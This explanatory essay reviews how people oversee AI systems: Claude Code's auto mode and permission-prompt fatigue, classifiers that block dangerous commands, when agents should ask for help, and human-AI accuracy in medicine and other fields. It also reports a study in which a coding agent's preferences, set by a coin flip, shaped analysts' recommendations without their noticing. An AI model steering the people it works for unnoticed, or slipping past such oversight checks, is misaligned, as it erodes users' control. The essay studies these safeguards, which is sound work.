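The Italian technology site Punto Informatico, in *Auto mode di Claude Code*, called the new default a dangerous choice. Vonk (2026) had already chosen auto mode, but pointed out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default also applies to people who have never thought about it. This concern is reasonable, because someone who turns on auto mode knows that a classifier has taken over the checking, while a new user may assume that the agent will ask before doing anything serious. But the old default also misled anyone who thought that quickly clicking to approve actions was protecting them.

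### Why people reject plans but not commands

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts, but they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks.

Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them, and the 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Lenders similarly struggle to show that their review of credit scores is meaningful. The planted commands are much better evidence of how carefully users review. Users may reject a good plan because they have changed their mind or want to add a detail, so the 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't prove careful review.

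Still, the gap makes sense because a plan describes the agent's goal, and the user knows things about that goal that the agent doesn't, such as which customers still depend on an old feature. A single command is often a technical detail whose effects are hard to see without the rest of the task. Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions found a similar division, in which users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

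If people approve a coding agent's plans and leave the commands to a classifier, they can still defer too much to the agent on the plans. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to study data with a coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four choices about the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made an honest case for that option. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip, and they followed the agent's preference 86% of the time.

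Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. But the coin determined most of the analysis, and the analysts often didn't realise how much the agent had influenced them. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

A user who approves a detailed plan could be in the same position. One remedy suggested by the pilot studies is to have users write down their goals and any firm preferences before they see the agent's plan. The agent could also set out the main alternatives without recommending one. Herdagdelen and colleagues' main results don't show whether either approach would reduce deference.

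Expertise seems to help people oversee an agent's work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a study in which 20 professionals did the same data-science task with an agent. Those who handed more work to the agent got further, but their solutions were more often invalid. Experts tended to split the task into parts and check the agent's output, even when this meant finishing less.

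People can also review the finished work. Claude writes about 90% of the Claude Code team's code, and the team says that nobody keeps the whole program in their head, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The team uses automated tests and AI reviewers, and bases the amount of human approval on each change's risk (InfoQ, *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code*, 2026). This is a form of referral, like sending only the difficult mammograms to radiologists. Reviewing finished work is suitable for unreleased code, but not for actions such as deleting files, because a later review can't restore them.

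### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervised Claude Code before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before handing control back to the user. Anthropic attributes the difference to people moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber, in *the human in the loop illusion*, also takes these figures as a sign that the situation is more complicated than nobody reviewing anything.

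The interruptions are encouraging, but they don't show that people catch dangerous actions. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, and an agent that no longer waits for approval gives people more chances to interrupt it.

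Interrupting an agent also takes time. Someone who notices after ten minutes that the agent is rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version. A command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it, so dangerous commands need a check before they run. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, though a model judged this from limited information.

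Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The company would benefit from the absence of such a rule, but its experiment with planted commands supports the argument. It would be more useful to require that people be able to see what the agent is doing and stop it, provided that something else guards against the actions they can't stop in time.

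### When an agent should ask for help

An agent can also stop to ask a question even when no permission system requires it. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and only 11% were to request approval or confirmation.

A person who supervises many agents has little time to answer questions from each one. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude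 sessions come from agents waiting for a person.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, propose that an agent should ask only when the answer is likely to improve the result. "Support" in their method can come from a person, a database or another tool. They define the value of support as

value = P(support would make the result materially better),

given the task and the agent's first answer. This differs from the agent's uncertainty. An agent may be very unsure about something that the user can't help with, or confident about something that the user knows is wrong.

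The method makes requests as rare as possible while limiting the share of useful ones that the agent misses:

P(agent doesn't ask | support would have helped) ≤ ε.

The designer chooses ε, the acceptable share of missed opportunities. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy is to ask whenever the value of support is above a threshold. A smaller ε lowers the threshold, so the agent asks more often.

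Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, and a person's answer would improve 50 of them. The agent has good reason to expect help with 50 of the 1,000 decisions, and an answer would improve 30 of those. It would also improve 15 of another 150 decisions that are less promising, and five of the remaining 800.

| When the agent asks | Questions | Useful questions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1,000 | 0 of 50 |
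| In the two more promising groups | 200 | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Only in the most promising group | 50 | 20 of 50 (40%) |

With ε at 10%, the agent asks 200 questions. Catching the last five useful ones would take 800 more.

In practice, the agent has to estimate the value of support. It learns whether a question would have helped only by asking it, so an agent that never asked about decisions it rated safe could not detect its errors among them. The method therefore has the agent also ask about a small random share of those decisions, and adjusts the threshold using the results. Kiyani and colleagues prove that this keeps the share of missed opportunities at or below the target, within a margin of error that shrinks as useful cases accumulate.

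The researchers tested the method with three older language models on four tasks: medical diagnosis, questions about data tables, household planning and difficult maths problems. They compared it with letting each model decide when to ask, and set the target so that both approaches missed about the same share of useful requests. A version that learned from the wording of each task asked for help less often in all 12 combinations of model and task. A version that used only the model's confidence was unreliable and sometimes asked much more often. This suggests that agents are poor judges of when they need help, even if they use the help well.

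The experiments didn't include coding agents or live human supervisors. The help came from sources such as patient records, database queries and a stronger model. The method also treats every missed opportunity to ask for help as equally bad, whether the agent is naming a variable or deleting a customer database. A coding agent would need a stricter limit for irreversible actions.

The definition of value nevertheless explains why permission prompts prevent so little harm. If 1% of commands are dangerous and the person stops 13.6% of those, about one prompt in 735 prevents harm. After 50 prompts, when the person stops only 5% of dangerous commands, one prompt in 2,000 does.

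Asking for approval less often could even stop more dangerous commands, if it keeps people alert. Suppose an agent sends 200 prompts in a session, ten of them for dangerous commands, and a tired person stops 5% of those ten, or one every two sessions. A more selective agent might send only 20 prompts, including six of the dangerous commands. If the person then stops 17% of the six, as the testers did early in their sessions, that is about one per session. Kiyani and colleagues' method doesn't account for how earlier questions affect the quality of later answers. But stopping one dangerous command in ten is still far too few, so a classifier should do most of the blocking, and the agent should ask only about things that only the user knows, such as which branches they wanted to delete.

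## Matching the arrangement to the context

In Claude Code, a classifier checks the commands because it is better than the user at spotting dangerous ones, and the user approves the plans because only the user knows what the work is for. This division wouldn't help a driver about to hit a stopped car, because the driver has no time to approve anything. The table compares the eight cases by the features that best explain such differences.

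| Case and main arrangement | Time to decide | Cost of an error, and whether anyone can undo it | How common errors are | When the truth comes out | Who is more accurate | What the person knows that the model doesn't | Volume | Who must answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School tutoring (aide) | Under a minute | Small; the next message can fix it | Common among novices | Within minutes | Expert teachers; the model seems to beat novices | The pupil's mood and past lessons | High | Nobody formally |
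| Pilots' diversions (hints or recommendations) | Minutes | Possibly fatal; low fuel rules out a second try | Unknown | By landing | Depends on the tool's data | Traffic, and anything else outside the data | One or two in a career | The captain |
| Child-welfare hotline (decision support) | Hours to a day | Severe; a later report can reopen the case | Unknown | Months or years, if ever | Unclear | The full allegation and the family's present situation | Over 10,000 calls a year | The supervisor |
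| Credit scoring (decision support or automated decision) | Seconds to days | A lost loan; an appeal may restore it | Unknown | Years; never for refused applicants | Unclear | Errors in the file, the applicant's explanation | Very high | The lender, sometimes the credit bureau |
| Nairobi clinics (advisory failsafe) | Minutes | Usually small, occasionally fatal | Very common in the notes | Days to years | Unclear | Whatever the notes leave out | Over 1,000 visits a day | The clinician |
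| Emergency braking (acting failsafe) | About a second | Injury or death; permanent | Very rare per journey | At once | The system, in the last second | Whether the driver is about to steer away | Constant | The driver and the carmaker |
| Mammograms (referral, failsafe or automation) | Days | A missed cancer may grow for years; further tests correct a false alarm | Few; about 6 women in 1,000 have cancer | Weeks after a recall, years after an all-clear | Close, and different for each model | Earlier scans | Hundreds of thousands | The radiologists or the programme |
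| Coding agents (acting failsafe) | Seconds, but most commands can wait | Usually reversible; some deletions aren't | Dangerous commands are rare | Minutes to months | The classifier, for clearly dangerous commands | What the user wants | About ten actions per instruction | The user or employer |

Several entries are rough judgements, and the accuracy column has the biggest gaps. In half the cases, nobody has directly measured whether the person or the model would do better alone, which a designer needs to know early on.

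### When each arrangement suits

An aide suits work that has several good answers, if the person can easily fix a poor suggestion. Tutoring is the clearest example. An aide can also suit a rare, high-stakes decision, such as a pilot's choice of another airport, because people get little practice judging when to trust a recommendation.

Decision support makes sense when the person and the model each have information the other lacks, and the person has time to combine the two. At the child-welfare hotline, the score condenses hundreds of records, while the screener has heard the caller. In *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2022) point out that people and models can also differ in their goals, their past experience and the way they reason. A banker may want to keep a good client, for example, while the model only predicts default. A developer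 can add a missing database, but more data can't settle a disagreement about goals.

A failsafe is a good choice when a person usually does the work well, or has to do it anyway, and serious errors leave signs that a model can detect. Whether it should warn or act depends partly on how much time there is to respond and how much harm a mistaken intervention would do. A car has to brake by itself because the driver can't respond soon enough. A coding agent's classifier can block commands even when there is plenty of time to ask, because the agent can usually find another way to do the task.

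Automated decisions suit large numbers of similar cases in which the model is at least as accurate as a person, one error does limited harm, and mistakes come to light even when no person decides each case. But a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and a county learns little about families it doesn't visit. An organization that automates such decisions also loses the employees who might have noticed the errors, so it has to pay for random checks instead.

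A person who must answer for a decision needs enough control to change it. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. The bank staff among them had to explain an automated system's loan refusals to customers. A better explanation helps such workers talk to the customer, but it doesn't give them any power over the loan.

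### Cases that fit badly

The Nairobi clinics don't fit the rule for failsafes well, because red alerts were so common there that the tool was closer to routine advice than to a safety net. But if errors had been rarer, the alert formula implies that a larger share of the alerts would have been false. A failsafe therefore tends either to interrupt constantly or to raise mostly false alarms. Constant interruptions can be worthwhile while staff are learning.

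Credit scoring seems largely suited to automation because it involves a huge number of applications and relies on numbers, but an applicant's file occasionally includes someone else's debt. A lender could approve strong applications automatically and have an employee examine every refusal. The employee would then spend time on the cases where private information is most likely to matter, although this wouldn't help applicants who get a loan on worse terms than they deserve.

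Designers will often do better to choose an arrangement for each step or group of cases than for a whole job. A single breast screening programme, for example, can combine automatic all-clears, human reading and a failsafe. Coding agents similarly need one arrangement for plans and another for commands.

### How a less accurate person can still help

A person who is wrong more often than the model can still improve on its decisions, so leaving the decision to the more accurate party is not always best. The arithmetic is simple for yes-or-no questions.

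Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and a person 60%, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cases and both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%. They disagree in the other 46%. The model is right in 28 of those 46 percentage points and the person in 18. If the two accept any answer they agree on, the joint result is

joint accuracy = 42% + r × 46%,

where r is the share of disagreements that the person settles correctly. To beat the model's 70%, r must be above 28/46, or about 61%.

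A coin toss would settle half the disagreements correctly and give a joint accuracy of 65%. That is better than the person alone but worse than the model alone, so a company that only compares its staff with and without the model would not see that the model is more accurate on its own.

Now let the model improve to 90% while the person stays at 60%.

| Out of 100 cases | Model right 70% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
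|---|---|---|
| Both right | 42 | 54 |
| Only the model right | 28 | 36 |
| Only the person right | 18 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 4 |
| Disagreements the person must settle correctly to beat the model | 61% | 86% |
| Best possible joint accuracy | 88% | 96% |

A person who settles 70% of disagreements correctly raises the first model's accuracy from 70% to 74% but lowers the second's from 90% to 83%. The second model makes far fewer errors for the same person to find, so a doubtful override is much more likely to be a mistake.

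People can still improve on a very accurate model by overruling it, as long as more than half of their overrides are right. Suppose the model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. A screener corrects 30 of them because of something a caller said, wrongly overrides the model in ten other cases, and accepts the rest of its decisions. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, however poorly the screener would have done without the model.

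Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove this last condition in general. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the pair keeps every answer on which both agree, the pair beats the AI exactly when correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. The proof doesn't require the person's and the AI's errors to be independent, but independence affects how much the pair can gain. If the AI is right every time the person is right, the person can only do harm by overruling it.

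The 70% and 60% figures come from *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013), a paper written in the days of expert systems. In its example, considering the advice also takes time. A person who rejects half of the advice at random has less time left to solve those problems, so accuracy on them falls to 40%. Joint accuracy is then 55%, worse than either party alone. But if people can tell in advance which problems they will get right, even only 70% of the time, and ask for advice on the others, joint accuracy rises to 74%.

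### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of this question before the spread of chatbots, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The coin toss produces the same pattern.

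The average combines two opposite results. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. If people's errors on the reviews were independent of the AI's, people settled about 60% of disagreements correctly and needed to settle 69% correctly to match the AI.

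These experiments mostly used older systems that sort cases into categories, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract results. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. The results had barely changed. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

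The shortfall estimate is based on only 171 of the 1,955 effects, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some of the agents' errors may remain. Still, two reviews that covered different systems and used different methods agree closely. The newer review also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is consistent with the mammography evidence on referral, though experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

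To learn when to trust a model, people need to find out quickly whether it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the first review and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only ten. When the AI explained itself and participants got this feedback, the person and AI together tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so the link is tentative. If it is real, explanations are more useful to a tutor, who sees the pupil's reply within a minute, than to a child-welfare supervisor, who waits much longer to learn how a case turned out.

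A model can also help people decide when to override it by reporting its uncertainty accurately. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), every version of an AI was right 66% of the time, but some versions' confidence was a better guide to when they were wrong. People who worked with those versions were more likely to beat both the AI and their own unaided score.

### Doctors and language models

Some of the clearest comparisons between a person using a model and the model alone come from medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only their usual reference sources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

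Access to a good model was evidently not enough. Part of the gap may reflect how the doctors used the model, since many of them had little experience with chatbots, while the researchers had written a careful prompt for testing the model alone.

Doctors gained more from AI in later trials. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage a patient, for example whether to start a treatment now or wait for a test. With GPT-4, doctors scored 6.5 points higher, about the same as the model alone, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues built a system that compared the doctor's reasoning with the AI's and showed where they disagreed. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% using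 ordinary reference sources, but they still didn't beat the model alone.

Written cases favour the model because someone has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and left out the irrelevant answers, so the doctor has no information that the model lacks. The Kano study suggested that the model's advice depends partly on who describes the patient, so a good part of a doctor's value may come before the model receives any information. These trials justify testing a model alone on well-described cases, but they provide much less support for leaving it alone with a patient. Models have also improved a great deal since GPT-4, which makes it even harder for doctors to add anything to a written case.

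### Four medical tasks with no overall winner

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of dividing the work on four diagnostic tasks. In the least familiar one, called displacement, the first doctor never sees the AI's answer. If the two disagree, a second doctor judges the case without knowing about the disagreement, and the majority decides.

| Accuracy | Knee MRI | Heart tracing (ECG) | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
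|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| AI's answer shown with the case | 84% | 82% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Doctor answers, then sees the AI's answer | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second doctor settles disagreements | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

The second doctor gave the best result in three tasks and nearly the worst in the fourth. The disagreement calculation explains why. A second doctor who works independently settles disagreements correctly about as often as any doctor gets a case right. That rate is 76% for the knee scans, well above the 56% needed to beat the AI, but only 54% for the heart tracings, where 67% was needed. A hospital could therefore use the accuracy of its doctors and of its model to predict whether a second doctor is worth having.

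The results for the second doctor come from a simulation that combined judgements the doctors had already recorded, so nobody has seen how this would work on a busy ward. It also takes more staff, because doctors and AI agreed on only 68% of the knee scans and the other 32% or so would need another reading.

Campagner and colleagues analysed data from much the same experiments and found that doctor and AI together were more accurate than either alone in only three of seven data sets. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and doctors who disagreed with it kept their original answer between 68% and 87% of the time. With the knee scans, they did so 440 times and were right in 202. These counts suggest that the doctors corrected the AI too often, which is the underreliance that answering first can cause. The researchers describe almost the opposite, a "dominance trap"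 in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

### Narrowing the choice

In the arrangements described so far, the person has to work out when to follow the model. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) removed that task in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. They recruited 1,600 people to play a game in which a wildfire spreads across a map of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out the fire on one tile, aiming to save as much forest as possible.

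An AI that had learned the game scored every burning tile from 0 to 1. The system then greyed out the weaker options and let the player choose among the rest. Apart from a small random adjustment, a tile stayed available if

its score ≥ the best score − ε.

When ε is 0, the player can choose only the AI's top-ranked tile, and when it is 1, any tile is allowed. Players performed best with ε at around 0.1. They did about 30% better than people playing alone and 2.3% better than the AI, even though the AI was far better than unaided players.

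The system probably worked because it prevented players' worst mistakes and still let them use their judgement where the AI rated the options about equally. The arrangement is level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, except that players can't reject the whole list.

The best value of ε will vary by task, and finding it takes experiments. Straitouri and colleagues prove that average performance changes smoothly with ε, so a designer can try a few widely spaced values, drop the ranges that perform badly and search the rest more finely. Their method found the best value with fewer games than searching the whole range evenly.

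Results from a game about a fire may not carry over to a hospital or a cockpit. The player and the AI also saw the same map, so the game doesn't show what happens when the AI lacks an important fact. For example, a tool of this kind might have greyed out every airport except Hanover because it didn't know that Hanover was filling up that night. Outside a game, the person would need a way to bring an option back, and would then have to decide again when to distrust the model.

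### Losing the skill

Some arrangements make people worse at the work over time, and a short trial won't detect this. The most discussed evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a bowel examination. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

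Critics pointed out that the comparison wasn't randomised and that the centres had become much busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period against 795 in the first. Tired or hurried doctors would also find fewer adenomas. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Unless the AI was harmful, something else had probably changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had done thousands of examinations to lose a skill, though perhaps long enough for them to get used to waiting for a marker on the screen.

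The study justifies further research but is a poor basis for a precise estimate. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to use the AI for a year, then have all the doctors in the study work without it for a month.

How much a loss of skill matters depends on the arrangement. Suppose doctors' own detection rate falls by six percentage points. If they work without the AI only when it breaks down, in one examination out of 100, the overall detection rate drops by only 0.06 points. But if the programme relies on them to notice what the AI misses, their weaker skill affects every examination.

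People get no practice at a task that is automated, but they still do the work themselves when the AI is a failsafe that stays silent. Cabitza and colleagues also expect doctors to lose less skill if they answer before seeing the AI's view, though they didn't measure this. The support agents who kept working faster when their assistant broke down show that people can learn from a model as well as rely on it. An employer could find out which is happening by scheduling some work without the model and tracking the results.

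### How published criteria compare

In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) used the research literature to create a scoring sheet with 18 criteria, including the complexity of the task, knowledge that is hard to write down, high stakes, the need to keep up skills and the need to work at a larger scale. Low totals favour automation. Medium totals favour "augmentation", in which the AI informs or advises a person, and high totals favour "collaboration", a longer exchange in which each side builds on the other's work.

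The researchers tried the sheet on nine scientific tasks. Photographing museum specimens scored 16, the lowest total, which made it a candidate for automation. Choosing the next experiment to improve a protein crystal scored 35, which made it a candidate for collaboration. Both results are sensible, but the trial only shows that people can fill in the sheet. Nobody tested whether the recommended arrangement worked better than another.

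Much of the sheet agrees with the rules drawn from the eight cases, especially on scale, skills and private knowledge, but it treats high stakes differently. Irons and colleagues count high stakes as a reason to keep a person involved, which is usually right in a laboratory but wrong in the last second before a crash. They designed the sheet for knowledge work, so this isn't an oversight, but it shows the weakness of adding up points. A decisive fact, such as a lack of time, should rule out an arrangement regardless of its scores on the other criteria. The sheet also omits the AI's accuracy and has no place for a failsafe.

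Cabitza and colleagues take the opposite approach and consider little besides accuracy. Their chart is used to pick an arrangement based on three numbers: the accuracy of the people, the accuracy of the AI, and how well people judge when to rely on it. It led to the most accurate arrangement in all four of their tasks, but this was an easy test because they had measured the three numbers in those same experiments. The chart also assumes that people who see the AI's answer along with the case will do at least as well as the AI alone, which both of the large reviews give strong reason to doubt.

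A designer could first rule out some arrangements based on the time available, the law and the harm an irreversible error would cause, then use measured accuracy to help choose among the rest.

### What the research has neglected

Human-computer interaction researchers have worked extensively on explanations and confidence displays, but Vaccaro and colleagues found in their first review that neither significantly affected whether people and AI together beat the better of the two alone. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, which is the design hospitals are now testing with hundreds of thousands of mammograms.

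The typical experiment is also short. Berger and colleagues found that participants usually judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback. Such experiments can't show whether people learn a model's weaknesses, lose their own skill or stop reading its warnings. They are least informative about failsafes, whose main risks only appear after weeks without a warning or hundreds of false alarms. An experiment on a failsafe would need to run for months in a real workplace and include planted errors that the model is set not to flag, to test whether people still check their own work.

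Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* that most medical "decision support" gives doctors a conclusion but does little to support their reasoning. Their main example is sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A patient who is getting worse and one who is recovering can have identical readings at a given moment, so a model that uses only those readings gives both the same score. A study comparing five ways to display that score would not reveal that doctors need to know whether each patient is improving or getting worse.

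Lee and colleagues also consider the organisation in which the tool is used. The person using the system often didn't choose it and can't change it, yet has to defend its results to a customer or patient. Experiments with one participant and one model leave this out, because participants don't have to defend the result to the person it affects.
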